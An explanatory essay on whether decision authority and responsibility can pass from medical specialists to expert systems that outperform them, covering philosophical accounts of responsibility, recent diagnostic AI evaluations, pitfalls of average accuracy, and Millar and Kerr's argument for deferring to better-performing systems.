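# Whether responsibility can pass from human specialists to expert systems that outperform them

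## What can be handed over: the task, the decision and the responsibility

Expert systems are computer programs that make judgments people need specialist training to make, such as what a medical scan shows or which drug to choose. The early ones, in the 1970s, followed rules that programmers wrote by hand after questioning specialists. Most current ones are built with machine learning, which fits a program to many past examples. On some tasks these systems now make fewer mistakes than trained people do, which raises the question of whether they should also make the final decision, and who is then responsible for their mistakes. The Dutch ethics centre CEG (2018) wrote that using such systems in medicine may conflict with doctors' professional responsibility, but that leaving them unused may be unethical if they do what people hope.

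A radiologist might read a CT scan of a patient's chest and judge a small shadow on the lung to be an old scar, while an expert system rates the same shadow as probable cancer. On past scans where the correct diagnosis later became known, the system has been right more often than she has. Someone must decide whether to do a biopsy, which would needlessly put a needle into a healthy lung if she is right. But if the system is right, the patient could lose the chance of a cure by waiting six months for another scan.

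Whether the hospital should hand over scan reading to the machine depends on whether that means handing over the task, the decision authority or the responsibility for what follows. The task is to examine the images and reach a judgement, and the hospital has already handed that over, or at least duplicated it, once it runs the system on the scan. Decision authority is the standing to settle what will be done when judgements differ. A hospital could run the system on every scan and give it no authority, leaving the radiologist free to override it (act against its recommendation). If the hospital instead adopted a rule that every shadow above a certain rating goes to biopsy, the authority would move even though the radiologist still read every scan. A hospital can move the task by installing software and the authority by rewriting a protocol, but it is much less obvious how it could move responsibility,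 or whether it could do so at all.

### From MYCIN to Watson

The question is nearly as old as medical software. MYCIN, a program written at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for hospital patients with bacterial infections. Doctors often have to pick a drug before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, and few of them specialise in infections. MYCIN held more than 200 rules, each pairing a set of conditions with a conclusion or an action. The doctor answered prompts about laboratory results, allergies, the state of the kidneys and liver and the site of the infection. MYCIN then recommended a treatment and, on request, displayed its reasoning. It never went into routine use, but in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, which looks better given that they disagreed among themselves about some of the right answers.

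The philosopher Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, used MYCIN as one of his examples. He first considered the objection that computers do not decide anything. He granted that in a narrow sense, making a decision is just arriving at a choice, which a coin can do. In a broad sense, it also includes finding the options, weighing them, and selecting one on that basis. The objection must therefore be that computers decide only in the narrow sense. Moor's counterexample was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, adjusted the formula with experience, and eventually beat a champion. He considered this decision making in the broad sense. He did not think the program's lack of consciousness mattered, since people make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

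Moor distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide. He used the distinction to answer the objection that when people use computers to make decisions, the people are the ones deciding. Many Americans may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one has the power, which comes from an election. Voters use the president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. Moor's "ability" is what it takes to perform the task, and his "power" is close to decision authority, so he had already separated the task from the decision. He was also quite willing to hand both to computers. He rejected the maxim that humans must always be able to override a computer, and asked his readers to imagine computer-driven cars that save many lives, with accidents rising sharply whenever people take over the driving. The only decisions he would never hand over were those about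 basic goals and values.

Moor held that responsibility stays with people. He wrote that computers are causally responsible for their decisions but not legally or morally responsible, so people have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computer is, how that has been shown, and why using it serves human aims better than a human decision maker would. He stipulated at the start that the computers he had in mind were not persons, and he drew his conclusion about responsibility from that stipulation without a separate argument.

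An essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, *Information, Technology, and the Virtues of Ignorance* (1986), considers what a glut of information and advances in artificial intelligence mean for doctors and for ethics more generally, according to a summary by Danny Reviews. Dennett reworked the material that autumn in a lecture, *The Moral First Aid Manual* (1986), around a case in which no computer does the judging. A philosophy department must award a fellowship to the best of 250,000 applicants and can't read all the files. Its members make a rough cut on criteria such as grades, use a lottery to reduce the rest to fifty or a hundred, and read only those. Dennett describes the lottery as letting chance take over part of the task "while still assuming responsibility for the result", and adds that this is the scary part.

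The members of the department, not the lottery, are responsible for the rejections, although at that stage they had no more control over the outcome than the applicants had. A lottery picks worse than a careful reader would, whereas an expert system may judge better than the person who consults it. That gives people a far stronger reason to hand the task over, but the fellowship case suggests that it need not change who is responsible for the result.

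In *The Singularity* (2015), Dennett asks whether patients would want their doctor to overrule a diagnostic system that is provably more reliable than any human diagnostician. If Watson, IBM's question-answering system, turned out to diagnose better than human experts, using its results would in his view be morally obligatory, and a doctor who defied it would be asking for a malpractice suit. An obligation to use the results means that the doctor must look at them and take them seriously, while a penalty for defying them means that she must do what the system recommends. She could accept the obligation and still find a reason in the patient's history to act against the system. Dennett would presumably want to leave her some room to do so, since the same piece ends with a warning about "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

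Learned systems make these questions harder because doctors cannot check their rules as they could with MYCIN, which made it comfortable to consult. A doctor could read MYCIN's rules and notice that one did not fit the patient. *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, by Millar and Kerr, considers systems like Watson that are unpredictable by design. Their programmers understand the code but cannot foresee the output, because the code works on a vast and changing body of data. Millar and Kerr argue that this makes such systems more like human experts. They draw on the sociologist Harry Collins, who observed that scientists who try to repeat an experiment from the published method usually fail until they have worked alongside someone who can do it, because the written rules do not contain the skill.

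Millar and Kerr argue that if such a system gets better results than specialists do, evidence-based practice (choosing methods by their measured results) will leave people "hard-pressed" for reasons to keep control of the decisions the system makes better. Keeping control would mean accepting worse outcomes, other things being equal. But they treat it as a further question who is responsible when a human expert and a robot expert disagree and things go badly.

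### What people mean by "responsible"

Suppose the radiologist overrides the system, sends the patient home, and the shadow turns out to be cancer. Whether she is responsible depends on what "responsible" means. She is causally responsible if her decision helped to bring about the harm. It did, and so perhaps did the hospital's long waiting list. Causal responsibility does not imply fault, since even a storm can have it. Role responsibility covers the duties of a position, and hers include reading scans with care. Answerability is the duty to give reasons for a decision to those it affects, so the patient may ask her why she took the shadow for a scar. Blame is moral criticism, and it is fair only if she had enough control and knowledge to have done better. Liability is the legal duty to compensate, which can fall on someone nobody blames.

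Much of this vocabulary comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out his distinctions. Hart also recognised capacity responsibility, which is the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, reason about them, and control one's conduct accordingly. Blaming a person makes sense only if they have this capacity, though someone without it may still cause harm and may even have a job to do.

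Suppose she follows the system instead, and the biopsy injures a healthy lung. The patient asks why. "The system rated it as cancer, and it is usually right" is a reason, and possibly a good one, but it is a different kind of reason from the shape of the shadow. The patient can't question the system either. The Blog of the APA (2023) makes this point about applicants who receive an automated decision. Someone can challenge a human decision-maker's reasoning, correct the errors and punish bad behaviour if necessary. Blaming a computer achieves none of this. So accountability, meaning the requirement to answer for a decision and bear consequences for it, gets weaker even where the decisions get better.

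In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Kuflik separated six senses of "responsible" to determine which could apply to a computer. He then used five of them in one question: how much functional or role responsibility could morally accountable people, acting responsibly, allot to a computer without keeping oversight for themselves? The table shows how this question divides the senses between people and the computer.

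| Sense | In the case of the scan | Its place in Kuflik's question |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Helping to bring about the harm | Not part of the question |
| Functional role responsibility | The job of a part in a working whole, such as flagging shadows | People might allot it to a computer |
| Moral accountability | Having to answer for what happens to the patient | Belongs to the people who do the allotting |
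| Honorific sense | Being a conscientious, "responsible" person | Describes how those people should act |
| Role responsibility | The duties of a post, such as reading the day's scans | People might allot it to a computer |
| Oversight responsibility | Making sure that whoever does the job does it properly | What people would keep, or fail to keep |

Moor ascribed causal responsibility to computers without hesitation, and few would object. Ascribing role responsibility to them is more surprising, because a role comes with duties and people dispute whether a machine can accept a duty. Perhaps the safest reading is that a computer can fill a position once held by a person with duties.

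Kuflik argues that an autonomous person can reasonably defer to greater expertise, "whether human or cybernetic", but cannot reasonably give up responsibility for oversight in the background. People must review, at least periodically, whether the expertise they rely on is working as they authorised it to, and must be ready to revoke the authority if it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kuflik distinguishes the ability to override a computer case by case from the ability to override it through periodic reviews. A hospital that audited the system's ratings every three months, and could switch it off, would be exercising oversight even if its radiologists could not reverse individual ratings. On his view, people might hand over authority over individual scans and still keep oversight of the system.

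### How people delegate to one another

Handing work to an expert system can be compared with the way people already delegate specialist work to each other. When the head of a radiology department asks a colleague to read the night's scans, she keeps some duties. She must choose well, picking someone who can read this kind of scan and has not just worked a double shift. She must also supervise, at least enough to find out when things go wrong and step in. The colleague takes on the duties of reading carefully, speaking up when a scan is beyond him, and explaining his readings afterwards.

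Suppose the head of a radiology department assigns a radiologist to read scans, and he misses a fracture. If he missed it because he was watching football, the blame is his. If he missed it because he had never read a child's scan, and the head knew that, she shares the blame. If he read carefully and she chose well, perhaps nobody is to blame, but the patient can still ask him what he saw and ask her why he was on duty. Delegation makes the radiologist answerable to the patient, but the head remains answerable too.

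The handover works only if the colleague accepts it. If the head sends the list of scans to someone who is on holiday and never opens the message, no duty has passed to him, and she alone answers for the unread scans. A person's agreement makes it fair to criticise him later for neglecting the job. Asking for agreement is also useful in practice, because someone who is free to refuse can say "I don't read children's scans", and the head then learns something about his competence when she needs to know it.

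The person who delegates need not be the better judge. Patients entrust their care to doctors who know far more than they do, and Kuflik uses that relationship as a guide to how much oversight to keep over a computer. A patient cannot check the diagnosis step by step, but can ask about the doctor's record, get a second opinion, and leave. So the arrangement can still count as delegation even though the system outperforms the radiologist.

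People readily speak of delegating to machines. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* calls such systems agents because people deploy them to perform tasks on their behalf. The delegator's duties to choose well and supervise apply to machines with little difficulty, and Moor's two questions about competence and value amount to a version of those duties. The delegate's acceptance of the task is harder to find, since a hospital installs a system without waiting for its agreement.

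Some acceptance does take place, but earlier and among other people. The encyclopedia describes a 1996 analysis by Cass of the roles involved in building and using an expert system. In that analysis, the human expert whose knowledge goes into the system has to identify the limits of her own expertise and of the system, anticipate trouble users may have in applying the advice, and refuse to take part if the problems are too great. Like a delegate, she has a duty to speak up, but she fulfils it before there is a patient.

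### A doctor alone, a doctor with a specialist, a doctor with a system

In *Who will bear moral responsibility?*, Anderson uses a thought experiment to isolate what the machine changes. A doctor carries out an urgent procedure on an unconscious patient. In the first version, the doctor works alone, and Anderson suggests that responsibility belongs primarily to the doctor. In the second, a distant specialist who knows more advises the doctor over a two-way video link. Anderson says this case is less clear, since the two must somehow share the responsibility, though all of it lies with medical staff. In the third, an expert system replaces the specialist, and its advice is again better than the doctor's own judgement. Since only one person is actively involved, there seems little choice but to hold the doctor wholly responsible.

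Anderson rightly finds this result surprising. The doctor exercised professional judgement in exactly the same way with the system as with the specialist, yet replacing the specialist with the system seems to have increased the doctor's personal responsibility.

Neither reliability nor decision authority can explain the difference, because in both cases the advice is superior and the doctor gives the treatment and may reject the advice. The two consultations could even look identical to the doctor. Rheingold's *Tools for Thought* describes a general practitioner and a pathologist who were not confident about which antibiotic to give a gravely ill girl. A programmer used a microcomputer and a telephone to put them in touch with an expert in Palo Alto, who asked whether the patient had recently had headaches or dizziness. Both a human specialist and a program like MYCIN would ask that question.

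Part of the puzzle comes from treating responsibility as a fixed amount that the people present divide among themselves. The philosopher John Ladd rejected this view in 1989, arguing that one person's being responsible does not mean that others are not, and that responsibility is often indirect and remote. If Ladd is right, the doctor on the video link was as responsible as the doctor working alone, and the specialist was responsible too. Removing the specialist then leaves one fewer responsible person but does not change the doctor's responsibility.

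How far this helps depends on whether responsibility means blame or liability. It seems correct for blame, which depends on control and knowledge. The doctor has the same control and much the same knowledge whether following a good system or a good specialist, so should be no more open to criticism for following the system. For liability, Anderson's arithmetic is closer to the truth. A patient receives compensation for an injury only once, so without a specialist who might share the payment, the doctor may have to pay more, unless the hospital or the manufacturer takes the specialist's place.

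Answerability does become harder for the doctor who relies on an expert system. When the family asks why the patient received this drug, the doctor on the video link can give part of the answer and refer them to the specialist for the rest. The specialist agreed to advise on this patient and owes an explanation for the advice. The doctor with the expert system has to give the whole answer alone. That doctor can at least read out the reasoning of a system built like MYCIN, but may have little to pass on from a learned system beyond its recommendation and track record.

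So the last step removes somebody who had accepted a duty towards this patient. In a further version of the thought experiment, Anderson takes the doctor away and lets the expert system carry out the treatment by remote control. He waits until this version to list the others who might be responsible, including the programmers, the medical experts whose knowledge the system contains, and whoever authorised its use. They were all there in the earlier version too, but the doctor at the bedside drew attention away from them. But their commitments were about the system in general. They can be asked whether they tested it properly and warned users of its limits, though none of them ever considered this patient.

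The radiologist is in the same position as Anderson's doctor, except that she is a specialist herself. Cass thought that a user who knows the field can evaluate the advice critically, as one would a second opinion, and therefore carries more responsibility than a novice for what she does with it. According to Cass, missing information about the context can reduce that responsibility, and so can a policy that obliges her to follow the advice whatever she thinks of it. A hospital rule that sends every highly rated shadow to biopsy is such a policy, and it would relieve her of the decision and of much of the blame for an unnecessary biopsy. The patient would then have to put the question to the people who wrote the rule, who could say how often it is right but not why this particular shadow looked like cancer.

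## What it means for a system to outperform a specialist

An expert system outperforms specialists when it scores better than they do on a given task, by a given measure, over a given set of cases. A claim that leaves out the task, the measure, the cases or the specialists is incomplete, because changing any of these can reverse the result. A system that assesses shadows on lung scans might beat the average radiologist at telling cancer from scar tissue and still lose to one who has read only chest scans for twenty years. It might beat both radiologists on scans from the hospital that supplied its training examples but beat neither on scans from an older machine.

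Under Millar and Kerr's criterion, a machine is an expert if there is strong evidence that it can consistently perform a well-defined set of tasks that people associate with human expertise, and that its results are on average better than the average human expert's. They judge the machine mainly by its success rate and do not require it to explain itself. People become experts when other experts accept them, and in Millar and Kerr's view a doctor's explanations only show the expertise she already has.

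The criterion specifies the task clearly and the specialists to some extent, but "the average human expert" may be a low bar. If a hospital replaced all its radiologists with a system slightly better than their average, the patients of its best radiologists would get worse readings than before. Millar and Kerr's own examples use different standards. IBM's Watson beat the two most successful champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whereas a driverless car would count as an expert driver if its safety record beat the average driver's by an agreed margin. Some medical studies compare systems with specialists at different skill levels. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites one in which systems detected ovarian cancer on ultrasound better than both expert and non-expert examiners, which is more informative than a better result against the two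 groups combined.

The criterion also leaves open what counts as a better result. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 shadows are cancer. The radiologist finds 40 of the cancers and sends 60 healthy people for biopsy, so she makes 70 errors and is right 93% of the time. The system finds only 34 of the cancers but sends just 20 healthy people for biopsy, so it makes 36 errors and is right 96.4% of the time. The system is more accurate but misses six more cancers. Even a program that called every shadow harmless would be more accurate than the radiologist, because it would be right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report both the share of sick people that a test catches (sensitivity) and the share of healthy people that it clears (specificity). The radiologist has higher sensitivity and the system has higher specificity, so neither outperforms the other on both measures.

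Testing whether a system outperforms a specialist requires an answer key. A biopsy can usually settle what a shadow on a scan was, but in many fields the key is just what another expert wrote down. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI. In 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or physically impossible, so a system that answered those questions correctly would have lost marks. As a system improves, errors in the key can hide more of its advantage.

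### From simple formulas to language models

Researchers compared specialists with calculation before expert systems existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl examined two ways of combining information about a person to predict outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would do well in training. In clinical prediction, a trained person weighs the information in their head, while statistical prediction uses a formula or table. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, depending on how strictly one counted. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better.

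Later reviews suggested that the advantage was real but modest. Grove and colleagues, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), combined 136 studies and found statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average. The methods were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) put the average advantage at 13%.

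Many of these formulas were very simple, and they did better partly because they always gave the same answer for the same facts, whereas a tired clinician might weigh those facts differently from one day to the next. But the formulas only combined facts that somebody had already collected, sometimes including clinicians' own ratings. Meehl's result therefore covered only that part of a specialist's job. It left open who was better at deciding what to ask or noticing something nobody had thought to put in the formula.

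The same limit applies to a recent test on the records of real patients. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce its own), on the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a large Boston hospital. The model and two senior doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages, using only what the record contained by then. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who or what had produced them. The blinding worked, since one of them answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists when asked to guess the source, and the other for 94%. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

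| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in the emergency room | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When the patients arrived, o1 was right in 51 of the 76 cases, compared with 42 and 38 for the two doctors. By admission, the first doctor had almost caught up, with 60 to the model's 62, and the differences at that stage were not statistically significant. The model's lead was largest on arrival, when the least information was available and a hospital has most use for help.

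Both doctors were specialists in internal medicine, so the experiment did not compare o1 with emergency physicians. The task was also somewhat artificial because, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge, emergency departments are often less concerned with naming the disease than with deciding who needs treatment first, whom to admit and what to do immediately. An earlier version by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Dropping "superhuman" was sensible, because a result from two doctors and 76 patients is better evidence that o1 outperforms those two than that it outperforms the best doctors.

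The same team ran five other experiments on written cases, and the result again depended on the measure. On 20 teaching cases, each split into four parts, an early version of o1 got a perfect score for its written reasoning on 78 of 80 answers, while senior doctors did so on 28 of 80. But the model was not significantly better than the doctors at listing dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses from the first information about the patient, which would matter more to someone worried about missed heart attacks.

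### Systems that choose what to ask

Microsoft tested the part of the job that Meehl's formulas left out. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The participant, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it. If the participant orders a test that the real doctors never did, this model makes up a plausible result, so that a missing one doesn't hint that the participant is on the wrong track. Another model marks the final diagnosis against the published one, and the researchers add up what the tests would have cost.

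Microsoft's entry, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another picks the tests that would best distinguish them, another argues against the leading diagnosis, another objects to wasteful spending, and the last checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model without the panel suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

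With one budget setting, the orchestrator was right in 79.9% of cases at an average cost of about $2,400. Twenty-one American and British doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9% at a cost of $2,963. The best reached 41%. But Microsoft had recruited only generalists, who in practice would have referred many of these patients to a specialist, and had forbidden them to look anything up because the published answers were online. The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, but the systems tended to do slightly better on those than on the full set, so the difference in cases did not favor the systems.

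Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital of generalists and specialists. For a decision about installing it in a remote clinic with one doctor, that doctor's score is the relevant comparison. For a teaching hospital, the system should be compared with the full process its patients go through, including referral, which the 2025 study did not test.

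Microsoft published a further study in *Science* in October 2026. According to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), general physicians could now use textbooks and the internet, and the orchestrator was still more than twice as accurate as they were on more than 300 unusual cases. In the earlier study it had been four times as accurate. Other things may have changed between the studies, but letting doctors look things up, as they do at work, probably accounts for much of the difference. The orchestrator also did better than physicians on scenarios from a large database of emergency admissions.

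On easier cases the gap nearly disappears. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* reports that human experts diagnosed 92% of a set of emergency cases correctly, while three versions of ChatGPT scored between 97% and 99%. It found no clear evidence that the models were better diagnosticians. When doctors already diagnose nine in ten cases correctly, a model has little room to do better, and most patients do not have the unusual diseases that journals write up.

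Whether a system outperforms a specialist depends as much on the task as on the difficulty of the case. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models were consistently weakest at the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that might explain the symptoms, and stronger at the final diagnosis and at managing the patient. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 randomly selected real emergency visits to test decisions about whether to admit the patient, order a scan or prescribe antibiotics. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was on average 8% lower than that of a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems, but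 a model that is good at naming diseases may still not be good at deciding what to do about them.

### How a better average can mislead

Even a fair test measures average accuracy, so a system can outperform a specialist overall and still be worse for some patients. Suppose that 90% of a hospital's patients belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority, perhaps people whose skin colour or body type was rare in the system's training examples. If the system is correct for 95% of the majority and 70% of the minority, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. A specialist who is correct for 88% of each group is less accurate overall, but patients in the minority should still prefer her.

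Among 1,000 patients, the system makes 75 errors and the specialist makes 120. But 30 of the system's errors fall on the 100 patients in the minority, where she would have made 12. By using the system, the hospital prevents 63 errors in the majority but adds 18 in the minority. Berz warns of this sort of pattern when she writes that overall statistical gains can mask systematic harm to minority groups.

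The hospital could avoid this trade-off by using the system for the majority and the specialist for the minority. It would then expect 57 errors, fewer than with either alone. But it must first find out that the groups differ, and a small test may not reveal this. A sample of 76 patients would contain about eight from the minority. The system would get five or six of them right and the specialist seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital must also have recorded which patients belong to the group. If the system does badly on people with an old rib fracture and nobody recorded rib fractures, the overall figure will not reveal the problem.

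Average accuracy also doesn't show how consistent a system is. A system might score 90% because it always gets the same nine cases in ten right, or because it gets each case right nine times out of ten. The hospital could run the second kind of system three times and take the majority answer, which would raise its accuracy to about 97% if the errors were independent. Repetition wouldn't help the first kind, which always fails on the same cases, but the hospital could at least try to find out which cases they are.

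Language models make such slips, unlike the simple formulas Meehl studied, and Kelly and colleagues at Google measured them in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). The exam has 544 elementary questions about text and images. One example in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* is to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. To do well, a model must answer each question, and slightly altered versions of it, correctly every time. Google reports that leading models improved significantly on the exam over the six months before its release. The questions are not medical, but an ordinary medical test would miss this sort of weakness if each question were posed only once.

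In Microsoft's study, Nori and colleagues ran several of their panels in parallel and had a further panel choose among the answers, which raised diagnostic accuracy from 81.9% to 85.5%. That removed about a fifth of the errors, which suggests that most were not slips that another attempt would have caught.

Specialists can still be inconsistent. People have studied this in exam marking for more than a century, and *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper about language models that conduct exams by chat, collects some of the findings. When Starch and Elliott had teachers mark identical papers in 1912 and 1913, the marks spread over dozens of points. In the clinical exams for British hospital doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass or fail decision in 25. A study of programming courses found almost no agreement among 28 graders who shared a marking guide,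 and the graders were inconsistent even when they re-marked work they had marked before. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* concludes that any examiner, human or AI, needs validating.

Doctors' judgments vary too. In one of the experiments by Brodeur and colleagues, 553 practitioners had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result, and their answers varied much more widely than the models'. So a system can be disturbingly inconsistent and still be steadier than the people it would replace. Human inconsistency is less dangerous in one respect, because a strict examiner fails only her own candidates, whereas a fault in a system that every hospital has bought will affect all the patients with that kind of scan.

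### From the test to the ward

Doctors on a ward get much less help than test-takers do. The journal cases in Microsoft's 2025 study all had a diagnosis worth publishing, and none of the patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the orchestrator would find a disease in someone who had none. This false-positive rate may be the most important figure for a clinic where most headaches have no serious cause.

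The Boston experiment came closer to practice because the researchers gave the model unedited hospital records, as Angelo (2026) reports in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*. Still, nurses and doctors had already seen the patients and decided what to record. Doctors also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds, but neither the model nor the doctors in the experiment had that information. Nobody acted on the answers, either. A score for diagnosis alone would count a model as successful if it got the top diagnosis right but also suggested unnecessary tests that could harm the patient, a possibility Peter Brodeur warns about in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*.

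*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes how rarely evaluations look beyond correctness. It cites a review of tests of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps on their own, in which 83% of the evaluations measured technical correctness, 30% considered how people used the system, and 5% followed its behaviour over time. Some systems that had scored 90% to 95% in controlled tests made almost no difference to the work once a hospital had them. The paper also cites research in which agents that rarely invented facts when working alone did so in nearly 14% of outputs when linked in a chain, because each built on the mistakes of the one before.

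The gap between test and practice can also work in the system's favour. By the time Brodeur and colleagues published, newer models had replaced the one they tested, and they expected those to do at least as well. A hospital will usually buy a later model than the one in the published study. That is probably good for its patients on average, but the hospital's evidence is then about a different system from the one it uses. Trials that follow patients forward in time would help with most of these problems, and Brodeur and colleagues call for them urgently. Microsoft's team plans to test its tool next on sorting patients in emergency waiting rooms.

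### Facts and choices

Every score described so far requires a right answer. Whether the shadow on the lung is cancer has one, regardless of what the patient or the radiologist wants. But whether to do a biopsy also depends on how bad the patient thinks a needle in a healthy lung would be, compared with leaving a cancer to grow for six months.

Whether to biopsy the shadow depends on both the probability that it is cancer and how the patient weighs the possible harms. Let *p* be the probability of cancer, *M* the harm of missing a cancer and *B* the harm of a needless biopsy. Waiting has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and the biopsy has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *B*, so the biopsy is better when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *M*). A patient who thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy should have the biopsy if *p* is above 10%. For a frail patient who dreads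 the procedure and thinks a missed cancer is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. If the system correctly estimates *p* at 15%, the first patient should have the biopsy and the frail patient should wait.

An expert system can outperform the radiologist at estimating *p*, and researchers can check this by following up many patients with the same rating. It may also be better at estimating how often biopsies cause complications, which affects *B*. But no follow-up could show that one of these patients was wrong to mind the needle more. Calling the system "more accurate" about *M* and *B* themselves has a clear meaning only if it means that the system is better at finding out what the patient thinks. If a hospital sends every shadow above a fixed rating to biopsy, it applies the same threshold to both patients. When a rating falls between the two patients' own thresholds, this rule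 will be wrong for one of them, however accurate the ratings are.

The earlier example has the same structure. The system made fewer errors but missed six more cancers. It spared 40 healthy people a biopsy, so it is the better reader only for someone who considers a missed cancer to be less than about seven times as bad as a needless biopsy. A researcher who reports plain accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without meaning to.

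Tests of treatment decisions often use a panel's opinion as the right answer. In the Boston study's five cases about what to do next for a patient, the early version of o1 had a median score of 89%, and doctors with their usual reference sources scored 34%. The marking scheme came from a consensus of 25 physicians. Some of what they agreed on was surely factual, such as which drug would be dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. But where the answer depended on how much risk to accept for how much benefit, a high score meant only that the model's answers matched the panel's. A patient with unusual priorities could reasonably reject those answers.

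English law already treats this part of the decision as the patient's. Berz explains that a doctor's duty in disclosing the risks of a treatment is to enable patients to act for themselves, and that she must mention any risk a reasonable person would think significant, even an unlikely one if it is severe. A system might be better than the doctor at listing the risks and estimating their size, but that would not mean it should choose among them, just as her expertise does not entitle her to choose without asking the patient.

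The line is not perfectly sharp. Someone could train a system to predict what patients would decide if they had time to think, and check its predictions against what patients did decide. For an unconscious patient, it might predict this better than a doctor or even a relative would. That would be accuracy about a fact, the patient's preferences. But many conscious patients have no settled preference until they have talked about the decision. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the Boston study, told *The Guardian*, in remarks that Angelo quotes, that patients still "want humans to guide them through life or death decisions". If the conversation helps form the preference, there may be nothing definite to predict beforehand.

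## Who should decide when the system and the specialist disagree

Whether a shadow on a patient's lung is cancer is a factual question, although only she can say how much she would mind a needless biopsy. When the radiologist and the expert system answer the factual question differently, Millar and Kerr argue in a chapter written for the 2012 We Robot conference, the hospital should act on the system's answer, provided that the system outperforms specialists at the task.

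1. If the best available evidence shows that one option is the most likely to turn out well, people ought to take it.
2. Strong evidence shows that the system gets better results at this task than the average specialist.
3. When the two disagree and there is no time to examine their reasons, their track records are the only evidence about which of them is right.
4. Acting on the system's answer is therefore the option most likely to turn out well.
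5. Decision authority in such disagreements should therefore pass to the system.

Millar and Kerr start from the principle behind evidence-based practice. A pharmacist should recommend acetaminophen for a high fever if it works better than the alternatives, and they think the same principle applies to choosing between two experts. They set aside obvious malfunctions, such as Watson answering "Toronto" to a *Jeopardy!* clue about US cities, and consider only disagreements in which both sides have some rationale.

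Millar and Kerr want the system to have authority and not merely to give advice. A hospital could agree that the system's answer is the better one to act on and still let the radiologist make the final decision, trusting her to follow the system. But if the argument is sound, she would make the expected result worse whenever she overruled the system.

### The four cases

Near the end of their chapter, Millar and Kerr imagine a robot that is right nine times out of ten and a human who "tends to score a seven". If both answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, the answers divide as follows.

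| Case | Number out of 1,000 | Whose authority gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | Either |
| Only the system right | 270 | The system's |
| Only the specialist right | 70 | The specialist's |
| Both wrong | 30 | Neither |

Millar and Kerr spend little time on cases where the system and the specialist agree. If both are right, nobody has a complaint, and if both are wrong, the specialist seems at least as blameworthy as the system.

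When the system is right and the specialist is wrong, a hospital that gave the system authority gets the good outcome. A patient might object that the doctor trusted a machine, but the doctor could reply that the machine has the better record. A doctor who overrode the system would have to explain why she preferred her own judgement to one with a better record, and Millar and Kerr think she would find that hard.

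When only the specialist is right, following the system harms the patient. People may forgive a human's mistake more readily than a machine's, but Millar and Kerr do not think this justifies keeping the human in charge. A doctor who followed the system could not have known that this was one of the 70 cases rather than one of the 270, and neither could a doctor who overrode it and saved the patient. Millar and Kerr conclude that the success of the doctor who overrode the system is what philosophers call moral luck, in which people judge someone by results she did not control.

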